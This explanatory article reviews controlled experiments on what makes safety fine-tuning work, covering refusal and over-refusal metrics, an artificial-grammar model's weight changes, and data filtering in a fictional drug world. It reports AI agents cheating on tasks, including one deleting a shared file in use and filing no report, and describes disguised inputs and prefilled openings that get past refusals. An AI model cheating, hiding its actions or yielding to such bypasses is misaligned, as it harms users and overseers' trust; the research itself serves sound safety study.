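# Which features of safety training data make language models safe? Evidence from controlled synthetic-data studies

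## How can an experiment show which training data makes a model safe?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. After its first round of training, it will continue nearly anything, including a request for help with a burglary. Developers therefore give it further training, called safety fine-tuning, which is meant to make it decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. This training partly works, but it is much harder to tell which features of it make the model safer, because developers usually change the number of safety examples, their wording, their source and the training method all at once when they prepare a new model.

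Controlled data studies try to separate the effects of different features of training data. Researchers train several copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single feature and compare how the copies behave. Most of these studies use synthetic data, which can mean a made-up language or, more commonly, ordinary text written by another language model. Such text is easier to vary deliberately than text collected from the web.

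### From raw text to a model that refuses

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. An algorithm goes through an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gradually gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, including its knowledge of locks and poisons.

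In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts paired with the responses they want. The calculation is almost the same as in pretraining. For each pair, the algorithm computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted response, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

Preference optimisation uses two responses to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation, is given in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) as maximising the average of log σ(β·r(preferred) − γ·r(rejected)). Here r(y) is how much the log-probability of response y has risen since the stage began, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are weights that the researcher sets. Training therefore makes the preferred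 response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start of the stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses or carries out a task, instead of training on ready-made responses. Human raters, another model or an automatic check score each attempt, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Safety data can enter at any of these points. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) lists supervised training on curated safety datasets, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and rewards written specifically for safety. Some developers also filter harmful documents out of the pretraining text, or have a model rewrite them.

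*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) built its safety training examples from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a model into bad behaviour. One was "How do I break into a house?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrote it as an instruction to write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, then wrote the response for the new model to learn. The response opens with an apology and a statement that an AI language model cannot help with breaking the law, followed by a reminder about ethical and legal guidelines and an offer to help with something legal instead. The instruction and the response together make one training example.

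Even this short text has many features that could matter. It has a topic, and its prompt is an order, whereas the original was a question. The response apologizes, gives a reason and offers other help. A particular model wrote the text, and it is mixed with 20,000 general instructions unrelated to safety. A study of training data varies one of these features.

### Two error rates

Studies usually measure safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, that the model gives a harmful answer to. Many take their prompts from AdvBench, which *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes as 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation.

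The experiment then needs a way to decide whether an answer was harmful. For AdvBench, *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing fine-tuning methods, uses a list of refusal keywords and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. A language model separately scores how harmful the response is, from 1 to 5. Keyword matching takes little compute, but it can mistake a safe answer for a harmful one. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), one model responds to a question about blowing up a house by calling the act highly illegal and dangerous and recommending professional help. It doesn't apologise or say that it cannot assist, so a keyword list made up of apologies would score the response as a successful attack. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge, which avoids that mistake but can make others.

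A low attack success rate is also easy to get, because a model that answers every message with "no" scores zero. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless, and built a test for over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request, typically because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that complies with everything gets full marks on the safe ones. An early Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, tested in the original study, came close to complying with everything. It refused almost none of the safe prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones.

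An experiment that measures only the attack success rate can miss an effect of the training data. Kim and Kim trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on refusals built in different ways. Both copies had an attack success rate of 2% on the harmful prompts in AdvBench, but one complied with 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest and the other with 71%.

### Why a league table does not settle it

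One apparently quick way to learn what makes models safe is to test those already on the market and see what the safe ones have in common. Many test results are available. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a benchmark of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

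OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly eighty times as often. Differences in how the companies built the two models must account for most of that gap. Those differences could include the pretraining text, the size and design of the network, the supervised examples, the preference pairs, the tasks and scores in reinforcement learning, and the order and length of these stages. Companies publish little of this information. Even if they published all of it, twenty models would be far too few to separate the effects of dozens of differences, which tend to occur together because a company that takes care over one stage probably takes care over the others.

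Comparing neighbouring versions of one company's model narrows the possible explanations a little. Faisal gives 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for the later figure is wide (1.2% to 7.8%), but even its upper end is well below 14.1%, so the improvement is probably real. However, a new version includes many changes, and the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

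AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran into the same limit when it used an automatic monitor to look for cheating in the records of its own evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that the specifics of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially shape how it cheats, and that capability is only part of the explanation. A comparison of finished models can show little more than this, and it doesn't identify which component of the training is responsible.

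Some differences between released models come from outside their training. Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The model fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest questions with the prompt and 14% without it. Its parameters were identical in both tests, so the training data could not explain the gap.

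### Changing one thing

An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature of the training data by starting each comparison from the same model and changing only that feature. Kim and Kim used base models, which had been through pretraining but no instruction training, to minimize interference from earlier refusal training. They drew 1,024 general examples from a standard instruction dataset and 256 safety examples from the collection published by Bianchi and colleagues. A larger model then rewrote each safety response as one short refusal followed by an explanation of at least two sentences. Kim and Kim made their variants from these rewritten responses, keeping the prompts and training settings the same.

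Two of the variants are ablations, which remove one component of the data or the training process to find out what it contributed. Trained on the full response, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. Compliance rose to 48% when Kim and Kim removed only the explanation, and to 71% when they removed only the refusal. The opening refusal evidently contributed more to the model's over-caution than the explanation did.

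An ablation measures only what a feature adds when all the others are present. The feature may have a different effect when some of the others are missing. To measure that, a researcher needs a factorial design, which tests combinations of two or more features.

Suppose a team trains four copies of one model, each on a different training set. The sets are the same size and contain the same harmful prompts with refusals. In two of the sets, the team replaces some of the general examples with harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. For example, "how do I treat food poisoning" is paired with "how do I poison my neighbour". Researchers call such pairs boundary prompts. The refusals give a reason in one set with boundary prompts and one set without them, and give no reason in the other two. The team then measures both error rates for each model.

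| Invented training set | Over-refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No look-alikes, bare refusals | 60% | 2% |
| No look-alikes, refusals with reasons | 40% | 3% |
| Look-alikes, bare refusals | 24% | 9% |
| Look-alikes, refusals with reasons | 20% | 4% |

Adding look-alikes lowers over-refusal by 36 points when the refusals give no reasons (from 60% to 24%) and by 20 points when they do (from 40% to 20%). The main effect of look-alikes is the average of the two, 28 points. Adding reasons lowers over-refusal by 20 points without look-alikes and by 4 points with them, so the main effect of reasons is 12 points.

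The interaction is the difference between those last two numbers. Including reasons reduces refusals of harmless prompts by 16 fewer percentage points when the data also contains look-alikes. If the two features worked independently, the fourth model would have refused only 4% of harmless prompts (60 − 36 − 20 = 4), but it refused 20%. In this invented case the features are partly substitutes, perhaps because each teaches the model to focus on the actual request and ignore alarming words.

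Two teams could correctly measure the effect of reasons and still disagree about how much they matter. If one team removed the reasons from the complete recipe, over-refusal would rise from 20% to 24%, and the team would report that reasons hardly matter. If the other added reasons to the plainest data, over-refusal would fall from 60% to 40%, and it would report that they matter a great deal. They would disagree because each had compared only two of the table's four cells.

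Adding look-alikes to training data with bare refusals raises the attack success rate from 2% to 9%, perhaps because the model learns that alarming requests are often fine. When the refusals include reasons, adding look-alikes raises the rate only from 3% to 4%. So the team that dismissed reasons because of the over-refusal results would have removed the component that was keeping the attack success rate down.

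With two settings per feature, a factorial design takes four training runs for two features, eight for three and thirty-two for five. Each combination also needs repeat runs, because chance alone changes the measured rates. On a test of 250 prompts, the gap between 20% and 24% is ten prompts. The number of runs needed is one reason ablations are much more common.

### Three levels of control

Researchers have the most control in an artificial world, a made-up language or set of facts in which they decide what counts as unsafe and supply all the training data. Jain and colleagues built one from an invented grammar, modelled on the way "design" is harmless next to "cycle" but harmful next to "bomb". Li and colleagues built another, MedSafetyWorld, from fictional drugs and their effects. Its rules, rather than a judge's opinion, determine whether an answer is safe. It is safe to say that a given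 drug leads to heart failure, since a patient may need to know about side effects, but unsafe to start from heart failure and name a drug that causes it.

Li and colleagues also pretrained their models from scratch, on about 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), so they knew exactly what each model had and had not seen. Nobody can know that about a model trained on web text. The models had only 135 million parameters, which made it practical to train many variants. However, the artificial world is less realistic than ordinary language use. A toxicologist has good reasons to ask which drugs cause heart failure, but a world with one fixed rule cannot include such exceptions. Experiments in the artificial world also cannot show whether their results carry over to ordinary language.

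Experiments that use matched variants of model-written text, as Kim and Kim's study does, give up some control in order to use real language, widely used models and standard tests. The experimenter no longer chooses the pretraining data, and the web is full of refusals, crime novels and chemistry. The rewriting model also changes more than its instructions specify. For example, removing the explanation from a refusal also makes it much shorter, so length becomes a confound, a second difference that might explain the result equally well. In this study, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct both rewrote the training responses and judged the trained models' answers. Kim and Kim checked its verdicts against human ratings and against a second judge, GPT-5.1, which supported the same overall trend on safety. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to the judge favouring its own style.

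The most realistic experiment changes one component of a developer's full training pipeline and leaves every other stage as it would be for a product. Only this setting combines the safety data with everything else that shapes a commercial model, including long reinforcement learning on practical tasks, which may strengthen or undo what the safety examples taught. The result applies directly to a model that people might use. But each variant requires a large training run, so developers can test only a few variants, with even fewer repeats, and usually cannot run a full factorial design. Outsiders can seldom rerun the experiment because they lack the data and computing power.

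Li and colleagues ran a partial training pipeline of their own. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, then applied supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. For the treated model, they inserted short verdicts, "Safe" or "Unsafe", at regular intervals in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Comparing it with the untreated model therefore measures the combined effect of the two changes. Separating their effects would require two more models, one with verdicts only in pretraining and one with verdicts only in fine-tuning.

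## What does safety training change inside a model that learned an artificial language?

Jain and colleagues trained a model on the invented grammar mentioned above and compared its parameters before and after safety training. The model has about three million parameters and learned the language in a little over eight hours on one graphics card, so they could repeat the safety training with different methods and examine the internals of each resulting model.

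### A language with a rule for safety

Whether a request is safe depends on both its verb and the object the verb acts on, which Jain and colleagues call the operator and the operand. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe.

Operands come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, each with a probability. A tiny grammar could have three rules:

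- S becomes A B or B A, each with probability 1/2.
- A becomes p q or q r, each with probability 1/2.
- B becomes s t or t u, each with probability 1/2.

Starting from S, one might pick A B, then p q for A and t u for B. This produces the string "p q t u" with probability 1/8, because each of the three choices has probability 1/2. The study's grammars have six levels of rules and produce operands of 15 to 25 symbols.

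An operator is a one-to-one mapping that replaces each symbol in the vocabulary with another. For example, one operator might move every letter one place along (p to q, q to r, and so on, with u going back to p). Another might swap p with u, q with t, and r with s. Every prompt in the study has two operators. If a prompt has these two and the operand "p q", the first turns "p q" into "q r" and the second turns "q r" into "t s", which is the only correct answer. The model learned four grammars, and the same operator symbol stands for different mappings in different grammars, so the model has to infer the mapping from the surrounding text.

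The experimenters defined safety by labelling some symbols halfway down the grammar as mostly safe and others as mostly unsafe. In the tiny grammar, A could be mostly safe and B mostly unsafe. Safety training used ten operators. Two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe with an operand from A but unsafe with one from B. Eight operators are therefore safe with A, and only two with B. "Design" would be one of the six that switch, and "give the history of" would be always safe.

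The correct response to a safe prompt is the transformed operand, and the correct response to an unsafe prompt is a null token repeated to the length of the operand. Jain and colleagues used only one token to imitate the low variation in real refusals.

Six of the ten operators appear in both prompts the model should answer and prompts it should refuse, so the safety data contains many boundary prompts. On new prompts of the same kind, the trained models answered at least 98.6% of safe prompts correctly and produced the null token for at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

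### The three training objectives

The safety stage started from a model that had learned the grammars and operators and would apply any operator to any operand. Each training example had a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For an unsafe prompt, y⁺ was the string of null tokens and y⁻ was the transformed operand. For a safe prompt, these were swapped.

Write ℓ(y) for the cross-entropy loss of the current model on response y. The three objectives are:

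- **Supervised fine-tuning:** minimise the average of ℓ(y⁺).
- **Unlearning:** minimise the average of ℓ(y⁺) − γ·ℓ(y⁻).
- **Direct preference optimisation:** maximise the average of log σ(β·r(y⁺) − γ·r(y⁻)), as in the previous section.

Supervised training only makes the preferred response more likely. Unlearning also makes the rejected response less likely, and the weight γ sets the strength of this effect. γ has to be small (0.1 or 0.01 here) because the loss on a rejected response can grow without limit and would otherwise dominate training. In the preference objective, r(y) is again the rise in a response's log-probability since the stage began. The function σ levels off near 1, so training has less effect once r is much higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

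Jain and colleagues trained a model with each objective for 10,000 steps at each of two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, producing six safety-trained models to compare. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters.

### Two clusters of activations

The model turns each token into a list of 192 numbers and passes the lists through six blocks in a row. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations.

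If safety training teaches the model to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, their activations should move apart. To check this, Jain and colleagues computed the mean activation for safe prompts, μ_safe, and for unsafe prompts, μ_unsafe, at each layer. They then measured, for each prompt x with activation a(x):

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. τ is positive when the prompt is closer to the safe centre and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one.

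After safety training, the safe and unsafe clusters separated clearly in the deeper layers. The gap was wider with preference optimisation and unlearning than with supervised training, and at the higher learning rate. The unsafe cluster also changed shape. After preference optimisation at the higher learning rate, 62% of its spread lay along a single direction, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

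Some separation was bound to appear, because a model that outputs null tokens for one group and varied strings for the other must have different activations for the two groups by its last layers. The clusters therefore confirm that the model distinguishes the groups, but they don't show how. Jain and colleagues examined the weights to find out.

### A small change to the weights

The study examined the first layer of the small network in each of the last two blocks. This layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. The change that safety training made, ΔW, is the new weights minus the old ones.

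ΔW produced outputs mostly in directions that the old weights could not produce, and it responded strongly to unsafe prompts but hardly at all to safe ones.

A two-dimensional example shows how the properties work together. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, (a₁, a₂), and its old weights turn them into (a₁ + 0.5·a₂, 0). The output depends on both inputs but always lies on the first axis. Now suppose safety training adds a change to these weights that turns the same input into (0, 2·a₂).

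| Invented input | Old output | Added by ΔW | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe (0.8, 0.6) | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1.2) | (1.1, 1.2) |
| Disguised (0.98, 0.2) | (1.08, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (1.08, 0.4) |

The change moves the unsafe output from 0.1 to 1.2 away from the safe output, which stays where it was. Later layers can then trigger a refusal whenever the second number is large. If these two outputs are the cluster centres, τ is about 1.2 for the safe input and −1.2 for the unsafe one.

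The finding about new directions is weaker than it first looks, because the real layer takes in 192 numbers and puts out 768. The old weights can therefore reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random direction would have, on average, at least three quarters of its squared length outside their reach. Safety training still added something beyond what the layer's shape guarantees. Jain and colleagues trained a control model further on ordinary instructions, without null tokens, and its weight change lay outside the old directions to a clearly smaller degree.

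Stronger evidence comes from a test that set the weights to W + α·ΔW and varied α from 0 (the old model) through 1 (the safety-trained model) to 1.5. If ΔW is the refusal mechanism, increasing α should separate the clusters further and change behaviour mainly on unsafe prompts, and it did both. In the invented example, the unsafe output's second number rises from 0.6 at α = 0.5 to 1.8 at α = 1.5, while the safe output stays at (1, 0).

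Raising α above 1 also made the supervised model more resistant to disguised inputs while barely worsening its responses to safe prompts. The example shows how this can happen. If later layers refuse whenever the second number exceeds 0.5, the model answers the disguised input at α = 1, where that number is 0.4, but refuses it at α = 1.5, where it is 0.6. The models trained with preference optimisation or unlearning did not show the same benefit.

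Safety does not seem to sit in its own separable part of the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety change. If those directions affected only safety, this filter should have preserved the effect of the harmful data and removed the effect of the maths training. It preserved both better than a filter made of random directions did. The result also held for models whose only safety training was preference optimisation.

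Jain and colleagues measured which prompts activate the weight change, ΔW, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues measured what happens when further training moves along its main directions. Both results can be right, because a weight change can respond mainly to unsafe prompts and still use directions that are good for learning almost anything. But Ponkshe and colleagues' result is evidence against treating ΔW as a safety module that could be locked in place. The artificial model also had an unusually clean separation to learn, since the null token was the only new behaviour in its safety stage.

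### How much comes from the single null token?

Jain and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model was to small changes in its input. For each prompt, they computed how steeply the score of the model's most likely next token changes as the input's numbers change (the length of the gradient). Safety training made the models less sensitive on unsafe prompts and more sensitive on safe ones. Sensitivity on unsafe prompts fell most with preference optimisation and unlearning.

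They suggested that the model is less sensitive to unsafe prompts because the preferred outputs for them vary much less than those for safe prompts. In this language the difference is as large as possible. The operators are one-to-one, so the answer to a safe prompt must change whenever the operand does, while the answer to an unsafe prompt never changes. A model that fits such data will give nearly the same output for all unsafe prompts, however it recognises them. The lower sensitivity may therefore reflect the use of a fixed refusal more than any general effect of safety training.

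The same doubt applies to the single direction that dominates the unsafe cluster. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied the source of this kind of concentration in OLMo 2, an open model with about one billion parameters. When every refusal begins with the same token, training on the start of the response pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in roughly the same direction. Labunets found that repeated openings were associated with activation changes concentrated in very few directions, and that more varied openings spread the changes across more directions. A null token repeated in every refusal is the extreme case of a repeated opening, so it could have produced much of the 62% by itself.

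Larger models have something like a single control for refusal, although their activations differ between kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. For each kind, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates prompts to decline from prompts to answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B these directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated). Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing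 information. A model trained on an artificial language can't show this variety, because it can refuse only by outputting the null token.

### Disguised inputs

Jain and colleagues then built inputs meant to slip past the refusal. They modelled three weaknesses that earlier research had described in real models:

- **Mixed operators:** the prompt combines one safe and one unsafe operator, like a request that wraps something harmful in a harmless task.
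- **Mixed operands:** the operand combines safe and unsafe material. In the tiny grammar, this means starting from S, which produces a string with parts from both A and B.
- **Unfamiliar operators:** one of the two operators never appeared in the safety data, although it performs the same mapping as an operator that did. This imitates a harmful request in a language that the safety data doesn't cover.

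The table gives the rate at which each model carried out the instructions instead of producing null tokens.

| Training method | Learning rate | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | Unfamiliar operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Higher | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | Lower | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference optimisation | Higher | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Preference optimisation | Lower | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
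| Unlearning | Higher | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | Lower | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

After preference optimisation at the higher learning rate, success ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% depending only on the type of disguise. Testing only one type would have given a very misleading picture of that model's safety.

Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than any single score. On plain unsafe prompts, the supervised model with the higher learning rate scored 99.8% for producing null tokens and 51.6% for carrying out the instructions. These can't both be shares of the same outputs, and Jain and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

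To find out why some disguises worked, the researchers repeated their measurements on those prompts. The activations were closer to the safe cluster than those of plain unsafe prompts, and ΔW had little effect on them, so later layers received almost the same signal as for a safe prompt. The disguised input in the two-dimensional example behaves this way. Its new output, (1.08, 0.4), is 0.41 from the safe centre and 0.80 from the unsafe one, which gives a τ of about 0.4. In a further test, the researchers added up to ten adjustable vectors to the input and tuned them to defeat the refusal. The more vectors they used, the closer the activations came to the safe cluster.

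Part of this result is circular because the analysis includes only successful disguises. If the model answered a prompt, its late activations must have resembled those of other prompts it answers. The finding about ΔW is more informative because it locates the failure where the safety mechanism should have responded but did not.

Later studies suggest that "processed as safe" is too simple a description of larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-chat, the activations of successful disguised prompts resemble those of harmless prompts in early layers but those of harmful prompts by the middle of the network. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that internal activations separate disguised from benign prompts in all eight models it covers. Some of these are base models without safety training, so at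 least part of the separation must come from the unusual form of the disguised text. Even so, a real model can evidently represent a prompt as odd, or even harmful, and still answer it. The failure then occurs between detection and refusal, a gap that the artificial model showed little sign of.

### Training methods, learning rates and data

The clearest difference in the table is between supervised training and the two methods that also use rejected responses. With mixed operators at the higher learning rate, the supervised model carried out the instructions 88.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% for preference optimisation and 27.1% for unlearning. This is the closest the experiment comes to a result about data, because it suggests that showing the model what not to write reduces how often it carries out the instructions more than refusals alone do. But the methods' formulas also differ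 in other ways, so the rejected responses may not explain the whole gap.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found the same ranking in ordinary language. They trained two copies each of three base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with a preference method called ORPO. On 2,000 disguised harmful prompts, the preference-trained copy always had the lower attack success rate: 21.8% against 47.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.4% against 44.2% for Gemma-2-9B, and 18.8% against 35.3% for Qwen3-8B. However, the supervised copies trained on 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 general ones, whereas the preference-trained copies used 11,179 pairs from the safety dataset alone. Some of the advantage could come from this difference in data rather than from the training method.

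The learning rate mattered nearly as much as the method in some cells of the table. For preference optimisation on the same data, raising the learning rate cut the success rate of the mixed-operator disguise from 56.1% to 31.5%, but slightly raised the rates of the other two, from 93.5% to 97.2% for mixed operands and from 93.6% to 96.1% for unfamiliar operators. A study that trains on two datasets at different learning rates could therefore mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the data, making a dataset seem safer or less safe than it is.

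Jain and colleagues trained all six models on the same kinds of examples, with the same ten operators and the same null token. Because they did not vary the data, the experiment cannot show how many unsafe examples a model needs, what share of the data those examples should make up, or whether varied refusals or refusals that give reasons would work better.

The artificial setup also leaves out what a real model has learned before safety training begins. The artificial model had learned the difference between A and B as grammar, but nothing in its earlier training connected either of them with harm, whereas web text is full of such connections. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this when they swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal. In nearly all their trained models, the effect was present from the first layer, which they took to mean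 that concepts of harm come from pretraining. Safety training on a real model may mostly have to attach refusal to concepts the model already has, which is a different and possibly easier task than teaching the distinction between harmful and harmless from scratch.

In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues describe the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses", and they checked some of their claims on Llama models. One hypothesis is that the model failed to refuse disguised inputs because the safety data didn't cover them. Every prompt in that data drew both its operators from the safe set or both from the unsafe set, so the model never saw an example of refusing a mixed pair. The data also left out two operators, and the model rarely refused prompts that used them, even though they performed familiar mappings. A few added examples might fix both failures, or the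 model might learn each new case separately and fail on the next disguise. Training more copies of the model with some of the missing combinations included, and testing them on the rest, would distinguish these possibilities.

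## Can a model trained only on safe data still learn unsafe behaviour?

The artificial-language model carried out disguised requests, perhaps because its refusals did not generalise to combinations missing from the safety data. A model might also generalise too much and combine harmless facts into a harmful answer that its training text never contained. In that case, deleting every harmful document would not make it safe. Li and colleagues designed MedSafetyWorld, a world of fictional drugs, to test this possibility.

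### One forbidden type of question

MedSafetyWorld has 10,000 compounds with invented names, such as carvoraidon, and 1,500 outcomes. Li and colleagues label each outcome as safe, such as strengthened frustration tolerance, or unsafe, such as acute appetite loss. A compound, alone or combined with another, can lead to an outcome. A program writes the training text from these links, using templates that imitate case reports, glossary entries and drug profiles, so each link appears in 1,400 wordings.

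A forward sentence goes from a compound to its outcome, and a reverse sentence goes from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Two directions and two kinds of outcome give four categories. A miniature world with three made-up compounds contains all of them:

| Compound | Forward sentence | Reverse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arvon | Arvon leads to better sleep (forward-safe) | Better sleep can come from arvon (reverse-safe) |
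| Belmide | Belmide leads to lower blood pressure (forward-safe) | Lower blood pressure can come from belmide (reverse-safe) |
| Corzil | Corzil leads to heart failure (forward-unsafe) | Heart failure can come from corzil (reverse-unsafe) |

Only the last sentence, at the bottom right, is unsafe under the world's rule. Suppose a developer deletes it and trains a model on the other five. These describe arvon and belmide in both directions, so the model can learn the general pattern that if X leads to Y, then X is an answer to "what causes Y?" Applying that pattern to the forward sentence about corzil produces the forbidden answer, even though every training sentence was safe.

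Li and colleagues allow forward-unsafe sentences because patients need warnings about side effects, a model needs this knowledge to avoid recommending a dangerous compound, and anyone can already look it up with a search engine. The last reason is the weakest, because a search engine will also answer reverse questions, such as which drugs cause heart failure. Both directions carry the same information, since someone who asked the forward question about every compound would end up with the reverse answer, so the rule separates questions by what they are useful for.

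### Five versions of the training text

Li and colleagues trained one of their 135-million-parameter models on each of five versions of the text:

- Baseline keeps all four categories.
- Filtering removes the reverse-unsafe sentences.
- Filtering-plus also removes the forward-unsafe sentences, so no unsafe outcome appears anywhere.
- Rewriting turns each reverse-unsafe sentence into a safer one that describes the outcome as dangerous.
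- Safety reflection uses the same text as Filtering and adds short judgments of whether the preceding passage is safe.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to refuse forbidden questions. They tried two attacks to get past the refusals and test whether the model could still answer. In one, they supplied the opening of the response and let the model continue, using two different openings and reporting the higher success rate. In the other, they fine-tuned the model further on harmless data before asking. An attack succeeded if the response named a correct compound.

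| Training text | Success with a supplied opening | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filtering-plus | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Safety reflection | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The rates for Filtering are too high to come from guessing. Each outcome has on average about 13 compounds that cause it alone, so a name picked at random from 10,000 would be right about 0.13% of the time. Rewriting did even worse than Filtering, probably because a model can also learn the link between compound and outcome from a warning that still names the compound.

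Filtering-plus nearly ended the attacks but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that drop occurs because Li and colleagues count forward-unsafe questions, such as what corzil does, as permitted, and this model never saw any text that could answer them. If the three permitted categories carry equal weight and the model got every forward-unsafe question wrong, its accuracy on the other two was about 81%. The filter may therefore have left the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Even so, a medical assistant with this gap could not warn a patient that a drug causes heart failure, which would be a serious loss.

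Safety reflection kept accuracy at 75.0%, but its 2.2% attack success rate came from a test in which Li and colleagues mixed a small amount of the original fine-tuning data, including the safety judgments, into the new harmless data. In their larger models, mixing cut attack success after harmless fine-tuning from 17.2% to 0.5% even without safety judgments. If the models trained on filtered or rewritten data did not get the same mixed-in data, the test favoured reflection.

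The content of the harmless data is also slightly unclear, because the appendix describes it both as safe questions in the reverse direction and as forward questions about pairs of compounds. If the data consisted of safe reverse questions, the model practised the same skill that a forbidden question requires, and some of the 43.2% and 62.0% could come from that practice.

### Why could these models reverse facts at all?

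People who learn a fact as a name followed by a description can easily recall the name from the description, but language models often fail to. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes experiments on models fine-tuned on invented facts in this order. When prompted with the description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Showing a model many reversed facts does not reliably help it infer reversals it hasn't seen. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) took 40,000 sentences about an artificial world, half of them the reverse of the other half. They trained a model on all of them except 200 of the reversed ones and tested it on those 200. With ordinary next-token training, it got almost none right. *RECALL* (2025) reports a score of zero on a similar test. By comparison, the 30.6% in MedSafetyWorld is surprisingly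 high.

Another type of sentence in the pretraining text may explain this. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. These methods produced reversal only when training sometimes hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, which in MedSafetyWorld would be the compound. If training never hid that entity, accuracy fell to 0%.

MedSafetyWorld may provide similar practice through what Li and colleagues call co-occurrence examples, which mention a compound and its outcome together in some other form. These outnumber the reverse sentences, and only the reverse sentences are described as limited to safe outcomes. If some co-occurrence examples name heart failure before corzil, the model is trained directly on the forbidden prediction and needs little generalisation to make it. Retraining the filtered model without the co-occurrence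 examples would show how much of the 30.6% they explain.

Even sentences that carry no information can enable a model to reverse facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data of a model with one billion parameters. Its success rate at reversing facts rose from near zero to as much as 50%.

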